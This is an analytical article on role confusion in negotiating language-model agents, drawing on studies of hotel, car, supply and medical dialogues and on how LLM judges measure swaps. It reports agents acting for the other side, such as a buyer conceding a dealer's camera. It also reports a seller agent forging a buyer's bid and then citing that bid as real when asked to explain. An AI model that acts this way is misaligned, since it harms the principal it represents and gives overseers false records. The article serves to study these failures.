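# Role confusion in language-model agents: how buyers and sellers swap parts, and what fixed roles do to prevent it

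## What a role is for a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several turns of conversation, with standing instructions and usually with tools such as a price list or a booking system. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Google, IBM and Cisco have published protocols that let such agents deal directly with each other, so that one agent can shop for a person while another sells for a business. In some of these conversations, an agent starts talking, or even making decisions, as if it worked for the other side.

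*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Salesforce researchers, gives a plain example of role confusion. A customer agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro negotiated for a room with a hotel agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The hotel agent came down to $140 a night. The customer agent took the offer and gave the guest's name, John Smith, and the hotel agent confirmed the reservation. The customer agent then replied as if it were the hotel. It wrote, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", went through the details of the stay, added "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" and asked if it could help with anything else.

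### A text with labels in it

A chat model only continues a text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run such models, opens with this point. The text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train a base model on a huge body of ordinary writing, then on text in the form of conversations. When someone uses the finished model, a program joins all the messages so far into one string and puts a speaker label in front of each to show who wrote it. The common labels are "system" for directives about how the model should act, "user" for messages from the person, and "assistant" for messages from the model.

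A language model has no separate channel for each speaker. In *Templates for Chat Models*, an older guide, Hugging Face writes that language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles". They rely on the role markers in the text and what they learned about those markers in training. Before asking for a reply, the program normally adds the marker that opens an assistant message. According to the guide, if the marker is missing, some models continue writing the user's message instead of answering it.

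According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the application rather than the model sets the label on each message. A developer can even send in "assistant" messages that no model wrote. The labels also determine priority: instructions from a system message override those from the application's developer, which override those from a user, while text under the assistant label has no authority. OpenAI writes that in all these conversations the model "is only designed to play one participant, called the assistant", so a customer agent is still the assistant, though its job is unusual.

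An agent's job description is in its system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation. (OpenAI now reserves the "system" label for itself and gives application builders a "developer" label, but people still call these instructions the system prompt.) In the Salesforce hotel trials, the shortest prompt for the buyer began "You are a customer agent." It continued with an instruction to maximise a private score, a list of requirements (one night, a king bed, Wi-Fi, at most $150) and the scoring rules, which added a point for every dollar under budget and subtracted one for every dollar over. The hotel's prompt had the same layout but rewarded revenue.

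An agent's task role, the part it has to play, is described in a page or less at the top of a text that grows with every message. Even the opening line is ambiguous, because a "customer agent" could buy for a customer or serve customers, and only the instructions below that line make clear which is meant.

### Connecting two agents

Suppose the hotel agent writes "I can do $145." The program running the conversation passes only that sentence to the customer agent, since each side's tools, scores and reasoning stay private. The sentence has the assistant label in the hotel agent's transcript, because the hotel agent wrote it, and the user label in the customer agent's transcript, because it came from outside. The program then opens a new assistant message in the customer agent's transcript, and the customer agent's model fills it in. The program passes that reply back to the hotel agent as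 a user message.

The result is one conversation with two transcripts, and the labels in one are the reverse of the labels in the other. Each model is the assistant in its own transcript, even the one playing the customer. Luo and Laban (2026) point out in *SPASM*, a system for generating artificial dialogues, that the same sentence means different things depending on who "I" am and who my partner is. A program that connects two agents therefore has to label the messages correctly for each agent separately.

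An ordinary chatbot's user is both the person it talks to and a person it works for. Anthropic uses "principals" for the parties its models work for, namely Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users. A hotel's sales agent is none of these to an agent shopping for a room. Yet the hotel's messages arrive under the user label, which normally marks an end user and carries the right to give instructions under OpenAI's scheme. That scheme also allows the user label as a catch-all for data, so the format is correct, but it doesn't show the model that this "user" is the seller.

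Some reasoning traces that Shekkizhar and colleagues collected show the confusion in their wording. One customer agent, deciding how to close a conversation after the booking, reasoned that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score anyway", though only the hotel was there to read the closing message. In another trace, the "user" is apparently the traveller who wants the room, then a few sentences later whoever will read the next message. The researchers caution that such traces often look like justifications after the fact, so they are weak evidence about causes, but they do show the model using "user" to refer to the hotel.

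### Labels, parts and powers

People use "role" to mean the speaker label or the task role, and often also the powers that come with the task role: which tools an agent can call and what it may agree to. In the hotel trials, these three differed in the following way.

| | Customer agent | Hotel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker label on its own messages | assistant | assistant |
| Task role | book a room for a traveller | sell rooms for the hotel |
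| Powers | save and evaluate offers, negotiate, accept or reject a price | look up rooms and prices, negotiate, make the booking |

In the John Smith exchange, only the customer agent's task role changed. Its speaker label and powers stayed the same. It had no booking tool, so its confirmation added nothing to what the hotel had already done.

Restricting tools won't always prevent role confusion, because some powers need no tool. An agent can offer a discount or accept a price just by writing a sentence. In a car sale from the same study, the customer agent said it could include a backup camera and keep the total at $35,000, as if it were the dealership, and the sales agent agreed. Restricting the booking tool to the seller would not have prevented this.

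### What counts as a role swap

A role swap is a message in which an agent speaks or decides from its partner's task role instead of its own. This follows the definition that Shekkizhar and colleagues give for what they call echoing. In their notation, agent $A_i$ has the identity $I_i$, and its model $\pi_i$ produces the message

$$m_t = \pi_i(s_t^i, m_{t-1})$$

where $s_t^i$ is the agent's private state (its instructions, history and tool results) and $m_{t-1}$ is the partner's last message. Echoing occurs when the language or the decisions in $m_t$ fit the partner's identity $I_j$ rather than $I_i$.

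The definition applies to single messages, so an agent can swap roles in one message and return to its own in the next. It also concerns only what the agent wrote, so a reader can identify a swap without knowing whether the model in any sense took itself to be a hotel.

A buyer that aimed to pay $130 and settles for $145 has not swapped roles, since giving ground is part of buying, and the customer agent's instructions explicitly gave it flexibility on price. Shekkizhar and colleagues told their human reviewers to count an agent as consistent "even if reaching agreement or compromise", and to ignore whether it had bargained well. One of their examples of good behaviour is a customer agent that called $170 a stretch and then accepted $175 with breakfast included. That may have been a poor deal, but the agent was still acting as a buyer. The agent in the car sale also made a concession, but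 it did swap roles, because the camera it gave away was the dealer's.

It is harder to classify a buyer that repeats the seller's offer to confirm it. A careful customer would write "So that's Room 103 with late checkout, $160 in total?", and this is not a swap even if every detail is copied from the seller. In another of the hotel trials, the customer agent told the hotel "you'll be getting Room 103 for one night at $160" and asked if there was anything else it could assist with. The room and price are the same, but here the buyer speaks as if it were providing the room. Pronouns are a good way to tell the difference, since they show which side the agent calls "we" and who it says is getting the room.

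A language model checking for role confusion can easily mistake honest repetition for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues instructed their LLM judge, a model that reads transcripts and classifies them, to look for moments when one agent repeats the other's exact language, especially when the repetition puts the repeating agent in the wrong position in the transaction. Without that qualification, the judge would also flag honest confirmations, such as a hotel clerk repeating a guest's request.

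A buyer that writes "We look forward to welcoming you" has swapped roles, because "we" can only be the hotel. The judge's instructions list that phrase as a warning sign. The message counts as a swap even though it is harmless and the booking had already gone through at a fair price.

The last case is a buyer whose tone becomes formal. The customer agent opens with "Hi there!" but ten messages later writes as formally as a solicitor. It has departed from its instructions, which asked for a friendly, conversational manner, but it has not swapped roles with the hotel, because it is still negotiating for a cheap room with a king bed.

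These cases are fairly clear because buyer and seller have opposite interests in the price. Role confusion is harder to identify when the conversation is about advice. Shekkizhar and colleagues also ran medical consultations, in which one patient agent began interpreting its own blood sugar readings for the doctor. Well-read patients often do this, but the agent wrote "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like" to its doctor, as if the doctor were the patient. The researchers concede that in such settings, legitimate sharing of knowledge can look like crossing a boundary, and that telling them apart takes finer criteria.

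### The names in use

Role flipping is the oldest current name for role confusion. Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, paired an "AI user" that gives instructions with an "AI assistant" that carries them out, and found in early trials that the two could swap roles. To prevent this, they wrote "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" into the assistant's system prompt. The two agents share a goal, so if the assistant starts giving instructions, the task may go badly, but neither agent ends up serving an opponent's interests.

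The Salesforce team uses "echoing" for an agent that abandons its identity and mirrors its partner. The name is slightly misleading because it suggests repetition. In one of the team's supply-chain trials, the sales agent said it had no details on the battery cells in question. The customer agent then wrote a complete sales proposal for 100,000 of them, even though it had no offer to repeat. Role flipping and echoing both refer to role swaps, the first in a cooperative setting and the second in a mostly commercial one.

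Persona drift is wider. It means gradual departure from an assigned character or manner, wherever that leads, and the buyer who turned formal is a mild case. Luo and Laban measure the two things separately. For drift, they ask the agent the same questions before and during a conversation, for instance what motivates it at this stage of its life. They turn each answer into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, $E(A)$, and compute

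$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

The drift score is zero when the vectors for the opening answer and the answer at turn $t$ point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. For echoing, a judge answers yes or no to whether any message in the conversation fits the partner's role better than the speaker's own. An agent can have a high drift score without ever swapping roles, but if it drifts into its partner's role, it is also echoing.

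### Why the partner matters

If a person were selling a room and the buyer's agent wrote "We look forward to welcoming you", the person would probably ask who was booking the room. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that swaps are unlikely when a human is in the conversation, and that the human would typically correct one that did occur. This is plausible, but their trials did not test it because they all paired two agents.

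They did observe agents failing to object. In one hotel negotiation, the customer agent began proposing packages in the hotel's voice, and the hotel agent accepted one. Luo and Laban report a similar case, in which a client agent that was supposed to be overwhelmed by financial planning asked its adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" The adviser agreed that a budget can be really helpful. Later the client offered emotional support, and the adviser thanked it.

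That second example is weaker than it looks, because the responding agent's printed prompt instructs it to chat as a peer and avoid structured advice, which leaves little of an adviser's role to maintain. The hotel agent did have a clear role. Its instructions covered revenue, upselling, discounts and when to end the conversation, but not how to respond to a guest who starts talking like the front desk.

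## How a role swap unfolds in a sale and what it costs

In the hotel negotiation that ended at $160, the customer agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the hotel agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shekkizhar and colleagues print the last few messages. The hotel agent wrote that late checkout would add $20 to the price of Room 103, bringing it to $160 a night, and asked whether the customer would like to go ahead. At this point both agents were still in their assigned roles, and neither had agreed to anything.

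The customer agent's reply, which included "I've saved that offer for you", was the first message out of role. Saving offers is a buyer's job here, and the customer agent has a tool for it, so only "for you" is wrong. The agent then listed the room, the price and the amenities as things "you'll be getting", and asked "would you like to finalize this booking?" The hotel agent had just asked the same question, and the customer agent never answered it.

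The hotel agent treated the reply as a yes and booked the room. Its instructions told it to book "after confirmation", and the customer's message contained the words "to confirm", but a careful clerk would have noticed that the customer hadn't accepted the price. The agent also had an incentive to overlook this, since its private scoring rule gave it 10 points for completing a booking.

### What the late checkout cost

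On top of the point won or lost for each dollar under or over the $150 budget, the customer agent's printed scoring rule gives 5 points for Wi-Fi, the only required amenity, and 3 each for breakfast and late checkout. The king bed adds nothing because the traveller asked for a king, and the rule rewards only upgrades. Without late checkout, Room 103 cost $140 and would have scored

$$(150 - 140) + 5 = 15$$

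With late checkout, it scored

$$(150 - 160) + 5 + 3 = -2$$

So the agent gave up 20 points for something worth 3. The customer's rule gives no bonus for booking, so if walking away scores zero, the agent would have done better to leave without a room. The late checkout earned the hotel at most 3 points, based on a tenth of a point per dollar of profit plus one point for selling an amenity.

This assumes that the printed rule applied to this run, which isn't certain. The printed requirements are for a stay from 25 to 26 September, but John Smith's booking was for 20 to 21 September, so at least the dates changed between runs. The researchers also mention that a city view can raise the customer's score, but the printed rule gives no points for a view.

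Even if the rule did apply, the 17 points would show how much was at stake but wouldn't prove that the swap caused the price. A customer agent that wrote "Yes, please book it" would have stayed in role and paid the same $160. The customer agent that accepted $175 with breakfast ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and never left its role. Under the same rule, its booking scores −17, worse than the booking with the swap.

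To measure what the swap cost, someone would have to rerun the conversation many times from the hotel's $160 offer, each time replacing the customer's reply with one in role. Shekkizhar and colleagues report no such experiment.

### A swap that cost the seller

In the car sale, a sales agent running on GPT-4o offered a Toyota RAV4 for $35,500 and an optional backup camera for another $500, for a total of $36,000. The customer agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied "I can include the backup camera for you" and said the total could stay at $35,000. This was its first message out of role, and the two agents had not yet agreed on a price. The sales agent wrote "Perfect!" and went to start the paperwork.

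The dealer got $35,000, which was $1,000 less than it had asked for and $500 less than it had wanted for the car without the camera. In this sale the loss fell on the seller, whose agent had stayed in role. It is unclear whether the price was below the dealer's cost, or whether a buyer that stayed in role could have got a lower one.

As a counteroffer, $35,000 with the camera is ordinary. A human buyer might have written "Could you include the camera and do $35,000?" and got the same answer. Perhaps GPT-4o read the message as a bid and found it acceptable, or perhaps it agreed more readily because the offer sounded like one the dealership had already approved. If the second explanation is right, a dishonest buyer could write like a salesperson on purpose. We can't tell from a single transcript which it is.

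### A proposal with no supplier behind it

The customer agent that wrote a sales proposal for battery cells ran on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at high effort, and its partner was again GPT-4o. The proposal was the agent's first message out of role. It began "Great news—we can meet your requirements" and offered the 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, for a total of $320,000, with delivery in 25 days. The agent's printed reasoning still describes a buyer asking for quotes.

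No terms had been agreed, so the customer agent set them all itself. Only the sales agent could check stock in these trials, so the customer agent had no basis for the price and delivery date it gave. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't print the sales agent's reply, but if the sales agent agreed, it promised goods that it couldn't find in its own catalogue.

The proposal might matter even if the sales agent turned it down, because opening prices affect final ones. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, ran 100 sales between GPT-4 agents in which the seller always made the first offer. They found that higher opening prices tended to go with higher final prices (a rank correlation of 0.716). A buyer that writes the seller's opening offer doesn't know the seller's costs and could easily set the price too high.

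### A swap after the deal

John Smith's booking is the mildest of the four cases because the customer agent was still in role when it accepted the $140 price, and it welcomed him as if it were the hotel only after the hotel agent had confirmed the reservation. The price included breakfast and late checkout, and the hotel agent had offered it on condition that the customer confirmed at once. The welcome changed no terms, and its details were correct. The hotel's instructions also allowed only one booking per conversation, which made an accidental second booking less likely. The printed transcript does not show whether the hotel agent responded to the welcome.

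Under the printed scoring rule, the hotel bookings compare as follows.

| Booking | Price against $150 | Wi-Fi | Optional amenities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 103 without late checkout (available but not taken) | +10 | +5 | 0 | 15 |
| Room 103 with late checkout, swap while the price was open | −10 | +5 | +3 | −2 |
| Room 202 with breakfast, no swap | −25 | +5 | +3 | −17 |
| John Smith's room with breakfast and late checkout, swap after the booking | +10 | +5 | +6 | 21 |

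Of the three bookings that went through, the best one contains the most blatant swap and the worst contains none. Three conversations are too few to establish an average, but they show that we can infer little about the price from a swap unless we also know when it happened. Shekkizhar and colleagues report the turn of the first swap but not whether the agents had already agreed by then, so we can't calculate from their figures what share of swaps could have changed a deal.

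### Why completion hides the failure

The researchers count a conversation as successful if it ends in a transaction, such as a booked room, a sold car or an agreed contract. By that standard, both hotel swaps and the car swap succeeded. The hotel's booking tool takes a room number, the number of nights, a price and any amenities. For Room 103, these entries would be the same whether the customer agent had accepted the price or played the receptionist.

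Shekkizhar and colleagues write that 93% of conversations completed successfully "even when identity drift occurred". The exact figure, 93.2%, is the completion rate for all runs, not only those with a swap. The researchers looked for swaps only in the completed runs, so nobody knows how many of the other 6.8% contained one.

The published numbers are compatible with swaps preventing deals, helping them along or making no difference, because they don't cover swaps in unfinished conversations. Suppose a third of completed conversations contained a swap, which is roughly the study's average. Out of 1,000 runs, 932 would finish, 311 with a swap and 621 without, and 68 would not finish. If all 68 unfinished runs contained a swap, 82% of runs with a swap would have finished, against 100% of those without. If none of them did, the figures would be 100% and 90%.

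The researchers also found that conversations with a swap were slightly longer (9.6 turns versus 8.7) and concluded that role confusion doesn't make agents break off early. But the comparison did not include conversations that an agent broke off without a deal. Longer conversations also give an agent more chances to swap.

The study does support a narrower claim, which is that a completed sale is no evidence that both agents kept their roles. Newer work on negotiation has found that completion hides poor bargaining too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, ran 13 agents through 1,800 price negotiations each, against a programmed opponent whose limits the researchers knew. They measured how much of the surplus each agent won, meaning the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. If a hotel would accept $130 and a guest would pay $150,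 a price of $145 gives the guest a quarter of the surplus. They then split the average into two factors:

$$\text{share of surplus won} = \text{agreement rate} \times \text{share won per agreement}$$

The strongest models closed nearly every possible deal, so the agreement rate no longer distinguished them, but they still differed in how much they won. The test also includes negotiations in which the buyer's limit is below the seller's. Any agreement in these is a mistake, so a high completion rate is a bad result.

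A principal may not notice a bad price either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, and the company ran several versions of the market in parallel with different models. A stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version, while a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another. The employees rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the fair midpoint. Anthropic attributes the price gap to the quality of the models and doesn't report role swaps. But a role swap could go unnoticed in the same way, because a traveller who gets a king room with late checkout has no obvious reason to read the transcript.

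### Sellers who posed as their own customers

In all four cases, a buyer talks like a seller. Shekkizhar and colleagues also attribute some swaps to seller agents, but they don't print an example. They used only three models as sellers, all of which rarely swapped roles, so they had few chances to observe a seller talking like a buyer.

The clearest documented case of a seller taking the buyer's part is in *Self-Adaptive Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Multiagent Systems* (Nascimento, Alencar and Cowan, 2023), which describes a small book market with three sellers and two buyers, all running on GPT-4. A buyer had to send a purchase message with a price, and the seller completed the sale by sending a confirmation. Some sellers sent messages to themselves, "pretending to be clients, resulting in self-generated purchase confirmations".

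In the example the researchers print, a seller forges a bid rather than a purchase confirmation. One buyer, Agent5, had only asked the seller, Agent1, for its price. On its next turn, Agent1 wrote that Agent5 had sent it a message offering $25. The program added this line to Agent1's history, next to a real $18 purchase message from the other buyer, Agent4. Agent1 sold to Agent4. When the researchers asked it to explain, it treated the invented bid as real, writing that Agent5 had "previously offered $25".

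The forgery did no damage in this run because Agent1 took the $18 anyway. If it had held out for the $25, it could have missed its only real sale, and under the rules a seller with an unsold book lost.

This fits the definition of a role swap, since Agent1 wrote from a buyer's position, but it isn't quite the reverse of the hotel cases. Agent1 wrote a message on behalf of someone else rather than trying to buy a book itself. Nascimento and colleagues took this as evidence that their method lets new behaviours emerge. But the prompt was a running list of lines about who had sent what, and the model may simply have added another line.

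### Bad bargains made in role

In price negotiations that Bianchi and colleagues ran in 2024, GPT-3.5 made an error that can look like a role swap. The researchers instructed the seller to sell an object for ZUP, an invented currency, and mentioned that it had cost 40 ZUP to make. In 20% of its sale games, GPT-3.5 took its goal to be a sale at exactly 40 ZUP. With a buyer willing to pay 60, that price would leave the seller no profit and give the buyer the whole surplus of 20. Although this favors the buyer, GPT-3.5 was still trying to sell and had only mistaken its target price. The researchers report no similar error about a buying goal.

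They do describe Claude 2.1 as "completely forgetting its role" in another of their games, in which one player has money to share and the other has none. Claude 2.1 was the player without money, but it accepted a trade that required it to hand over $10. It was wrong about what it owned, not about which side it was on, so this isn't a swap either.

When playing the buyer, GPT-4 offered more than the seller's opening price in 11% of games, and in 41% when the researchers raised the buyer's valuation to about ten times the production cost. Such an offer benefits the seller, but the model is still bidding as the buyer.

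Buyer agents commonly overspend even without role confusion. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products and told them to reject any deal above the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost. Buyers using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over budget in 11.8% of cases, against 2.7% for o3. Sellers using the same Qwen model sold below cost in 7.9%. Some buyers with large budgets told the seller their budget, then paid more than the retail price when the seller raised its offer to match. The researchers didn't check for role swaps, so a few of these deals may contain one, but an agent can make all of these mistakes while speaking for its own side.

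*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) has a test for weak bargaining that doesn't depend on how an agent talks. A concession is strategic only if the agent gains something on its own priorities in return. The sellers in that study worked out what the buyers wanted and gave it to them without a compensating gain, while the buyers tended to withhold what the sellers wanted. Shekkizhar and colleagues, however, found that buyers swapped roles more often than sellers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a role swap were just an extreme form of giving in. The evidence is weak, because the two studies used different set-ups and Shekkizhar's team chose sellers that rarely swapped, but it suggests that training agents to bargain harder wouldn't necessarily stop them from taking the other side's part.

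## How often agents swap roles, and how it is measured

Most of the evidence on how often buyers and sellers swap roles comes from the study that produced the hotel and car-sale transcripts. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations and found swaps in 5% to 70% of them, depending on which model played the customer. The high rates are credible given how the researchers measured them, but the low ones are much less certain.

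### Twenty-two customers and three sellers

The researchers tested 22 customer configurations against only three sellers, for 66 pairings. They list nine customer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, some of which ran at several levels of reasoning effort. The sellers were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last two at medium effort. The researchers estimate that pairing all 22 configurations with each other would have taken about 2 million model calls instead of 250,000.

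Three of the four domains were hotel room, car and industrial supply sales. The fourth was a medical check-up with no money at stake. Its scoring rules rewarded the doctor for thorough work, such as ordering tests and writing notes, and the patient for getting its concerns addressed. Each agent's goal, scoring rule and tools were private, as in the hotel trials.

A conversation ended when the agents completed the task or when each had taken 12 turns. One turn could include up to ten model calls, because an agent might look up a price or evaluate an offer before writing anything.

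The researchers ran each configuration at least ten times. Ten runs of 66 pairings in four domains make 2,640 conversations, which fits the published total. That would give each customer configuration about 30 conversations per domain, ten with each seller, minus the few that ended without a deal. The researchers also tried three wordings of the customer's role. Ten runs of every wording would have required 7,920 conversations, so it isn't clear how the total was split among the wordings.

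### One verdict per conversation

GPT-4o judged each completed conversation using a description of both roles. Its output stated whether any message was out of role, which agent wrote it, and which such message came first. The researchers used that first message to identify the turn when the swap happened.

Each verdict covers a whole conversation, so a buyer that slips once while saying goodbye counts the same as one that takes over the selling halfway through. A rate per message would be much lower. Suppose a buyer sends nine messages, each with the same independent chance of being out of role. A 12.5% chance per message would produce a swap in 70% of conversations, and a 0.6% chance would produce one in 5%. These figures only give a sense of scale, because in the study the chance rose as conversations went on.

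The judge's printed instructions for the hotel domain list four warning signs, all about a customer who talks like the hotel. A general rule further down mentions hotel staff "acting as guest" but gives no sample phrases. The judge may therefore have missed some swaps by hotel agents, which could skew any comparison between the two sides.

The verdict may also combine two different mistakes. The instructions describe the customer agent as an intermediary acting for a customer, so it might write "I've saved that offer for you" because it mistakes the reader for its own traveller, not because it is speaking for the hotel. The judge would flag the message in both cases. The welcome to John Smith isn't ambiguous in this way, but the published rates don't separate the two mistakes.

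### Rates by model and domain

Shekkizhar and colleagues give these rates in their text:

| Customer model | Three sales domains | Medical check-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 to 73% | 15 to 18% |
| GPT-4o | 17 to 58% | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 to 13% | none |
| GPT-5 | 2 to 10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 fall in between. Their rates varied by about 43 percentage points across sales domains. Reasoning models averaged 32.8%, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

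GPT-4o swapped roles in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply-chain orders. With 30 conversations per domain, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39 to 73% for car sales and from 7 to 34% for supply chain. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Supply chain had the lowest rates for most models. The researchers suggest this is because both agents there represent businesses, so the customer's role is closer to the work models usually do.

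The Llama models swapped roles less often than many larger commercial models. The researchers take this as a sign that training matters more than size, which is reasonable, but two models from one company are weak evidence.

Shekkizhar and colleagues describe the medical rates as substantially lower and suggest that the doctor's clear authority keeps the patient in its role. The drop is large for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5 was already at 2% in one of the sales domains. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the study, rose from 11.5% to 30%, so the doctor's authority does not appear to have reduced swaps in that model.

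### Checking the judge against people

The researchers asked other AI researchers to read a sample of the sales conversations, with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged ones where possible. The reviewers didn't know the judge's verdicts, and their own verdicts matched 91.1% of them.

The text gives the sample size as 150 conversations, but the reported 91.1% agreement is impossible with that number, since agreement on 136 conversations would be 90.7% and on 137 would be 91.3%. All the published ratios fit a sample of 30 conversations per domain, or 90 in all, with 15 flagged and 15 unflagged in each domain. Sixty per domain would also fit, but the total would be 180, more than the stated 150. With 30 per domain, the counts would be as follows.

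| Domain | Real swaps among 15 flagged | Real swaps among 15 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | 13 | 1 |
| Car sales | 12 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 14 | 1 |
| All three | 39 of 45 | 2 of 45 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 82 out of 90 conversations (91.1%), 39 with a swap and 43 without. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 60 reviews.

The reviewers worked from the same instructions as the judge, so their agreement with it is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the instructions as a person would, but weaker evidence that the instructions identify the right messages. The researchers don't report how often the reviewers agreed with each other. The sample included no medical conversations, so the rates in that domain have no published human check, even though the researchers consider swaps harder to recognise there.

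### Four judges, one sample

Shekkizhar and colleagues also gave four judges another sample, of 100 conversations per domain. GPT-4o flagged 28.0% of the conversations, a model they call GPT-120B flagged 38.3%, Claude Haiku 40.9% and GPT-4.1 46.2%. A judge that flags 46% instead of 28% would have raised the published rates considerably, though the researchers' conclusion that their findings don't depend on the choice of judge may still be true of the ranking of models.

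The judges mostly differed in how readily they flagged a conversation. GPT-4.1 disagreed with GPT-4o on 20.4% of the sample and flagged 18.2 percentage points more, so only GPT-4.1 flagged about 19% of the conversations and only GPT-4o flagged about 1%. GPT-4.1 flagged nearly everything that GPT-4o did, and much more. The same calculation for GPT-120B gives about 11% and less than 1%.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was cautious and that their swap rates may therefore be too low, but their human review doesn't support this. The reviewers found 41 swaps in a sample in which GPT-4o had flagged 45, and they found swaps in only 2 of the 45 conversations it had passed. At that rate, GPT-4o would have missed swaps in about 3% of the sample that the four judges shared, so most of GPT-4.1's extra 19% would be false alarms. People could have settled the question by reading the conversations on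 which the judges disagreed, but the researchers don't report doing this.

GPT-4o was also one of the two agents in 23 of the 66 pairings, so it sometimes judged its own messages. The researchers say they found the same patterns with and without those pairings.

### Correcting the rates

We can use the human review to estimate how many conversations really contained a swap. If the judge flags a share $r$ of a model's conversations, and its verdicts are as reliable for that model as they were in the review, the corrected rate is

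$$\frac{39}{45}\,r + \frac{2}{45}\,(1-r) \approx 0.867r + 0.044(1-r)$$

The corrected rate counts the flagged conversations that really contain a swap, plus the swaps the judge missed. The correction changes a rate of 70% to 62%, 32.8% to 31.4%, and 5% to 8.6%, and leaves a rate of 25% unchanged.

When the reported rate is low, the correction depends almost entirely on the two missed swaps. The review included only 45 unflagged conversations, so the true share of unflagged conversations that contain a swap could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. A reported rate of 5% could therefore correspond to a true rate of 5% or 18%.

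There is also a problem with the assumption behind the formula. A verdict of "no swap" is probably more trustworthy for a model that seldom swaps than for one that swaps all the time. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false alarms even if the test is good. The usual remedy is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges:

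$$\frac{r + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Sensitivity is the share of real swaps that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of conversations without swaps that it does not flag. If the judge flagged 33% of all conversations in the study, the human review implies a sensitivity of about 0.91 and a specificity of about 0.94.

| Reported rate | Verdicts equally reliable for every model | Sensitivity and specificity the same for every model |
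|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 76% |
| 33% | 31% | 31% |
| 5% | 9% | 0% |

They agree in the middle and move in opposite directions at the ends. On the assumption in the right-hand column, the judge would flag about 6% of conversations even for a model that never swapped, so a reported 5% could consist entirely of false alarms. (The formula actually gives a figure slightly below zero.)

Neither assumption is safe. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether judges are equally accurate for different models. He had them mark exam answers and measured their accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5. In one comparison, a correction that ignored such differences made the better model look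 worse.

Low rates are hard to measure in other settings too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language-model judge to decide whether two peer reviewers had made the same criticism. The Rogan-Gladen correction changed the estimates most when the judge found matches in only 5 to 8% of pairs. When the judge found matches in about 20% of pairs, the correction changed the estimates by less than a percentage point.

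By either calculation, Gemini 2.5 Flash swapped roles in well over half of its sales conversations, far more often than GPT-5. But the rates for GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and the two Llama models are too low and too close together to rank.

The correction also narrows the gap between domains. In the review, 12 of 15 flagged car sales contained a swap and no unflagged ones did, which lowers GPT-4o's swap rate in car sales from 58% to about 46%. The supply-chain figures raise its rate in that domain from 17% to about 21%. The gap falls from 41 percentage points to 25, but this is a rough estimate because each figure is based on only 15 reviewed conversations.

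### Swaps that people counted themselves

The other large measurement relies more on human readers. Luo and Laban paired GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations. One agent played a client who wants advice, and the other played the responder, in conversations of up to 20 messages. Two trained annotators read 50 conversations from each combination and found swaps in 9% to 82% of them, depending on the combination.

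Swap rates depended most on the client's model. The annotators found swaps in 57 to 82% of conversations when GPT-4o-mini was the client, depending on the responder, but in only 9 to 12% when it was the responder to one of the other two models. A swap rate therefore describes a pair of agents in particular roles, and an average over several partners, like those in the sales study, can hide large differences.

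These numbers aren't directly comparable with the sales rates, because Luo and Laban's agents had no prices to negotiate and the responder was instructed to chat as a peer. They are more useful for testing the judge, Qwen-max, which flagged fewer conversations than the annotators did in eight of the nine combinations. With Qwen-Plus as the client and DeepSeek as the responder, the judge flagged 22% of conversations, while the annotators flagged 33%.

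The judge overcounted swaps once they became rare. Luo and Laban repeated the conversations after relabelling the history from each agent's point of view. The annotators found no swaps, but the judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations. The three highest figures (12.5%, 22% and 24%) all came from combinations with DeepSeek as the responder. This is direct evidence that a judge's false-alarm rate can depend on the models whose conversations it reads, and that a judge can report a swap rate of 10% or even 20% when there are no swaps.

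The human figures are also uncertain. The annotators agreed on 92% of a sample of 200 conversations, which is good but leaves 16 in dispute. Luo and Laban write that people read every relabelled conversation, but the caption to their results implies that they read only those the judge had flagged. The caption can't be right for the original conversations, because people found more swaps in them than the judge did. If it is right for the relabelled ones, the human count may leave out swaps that the judge missed.

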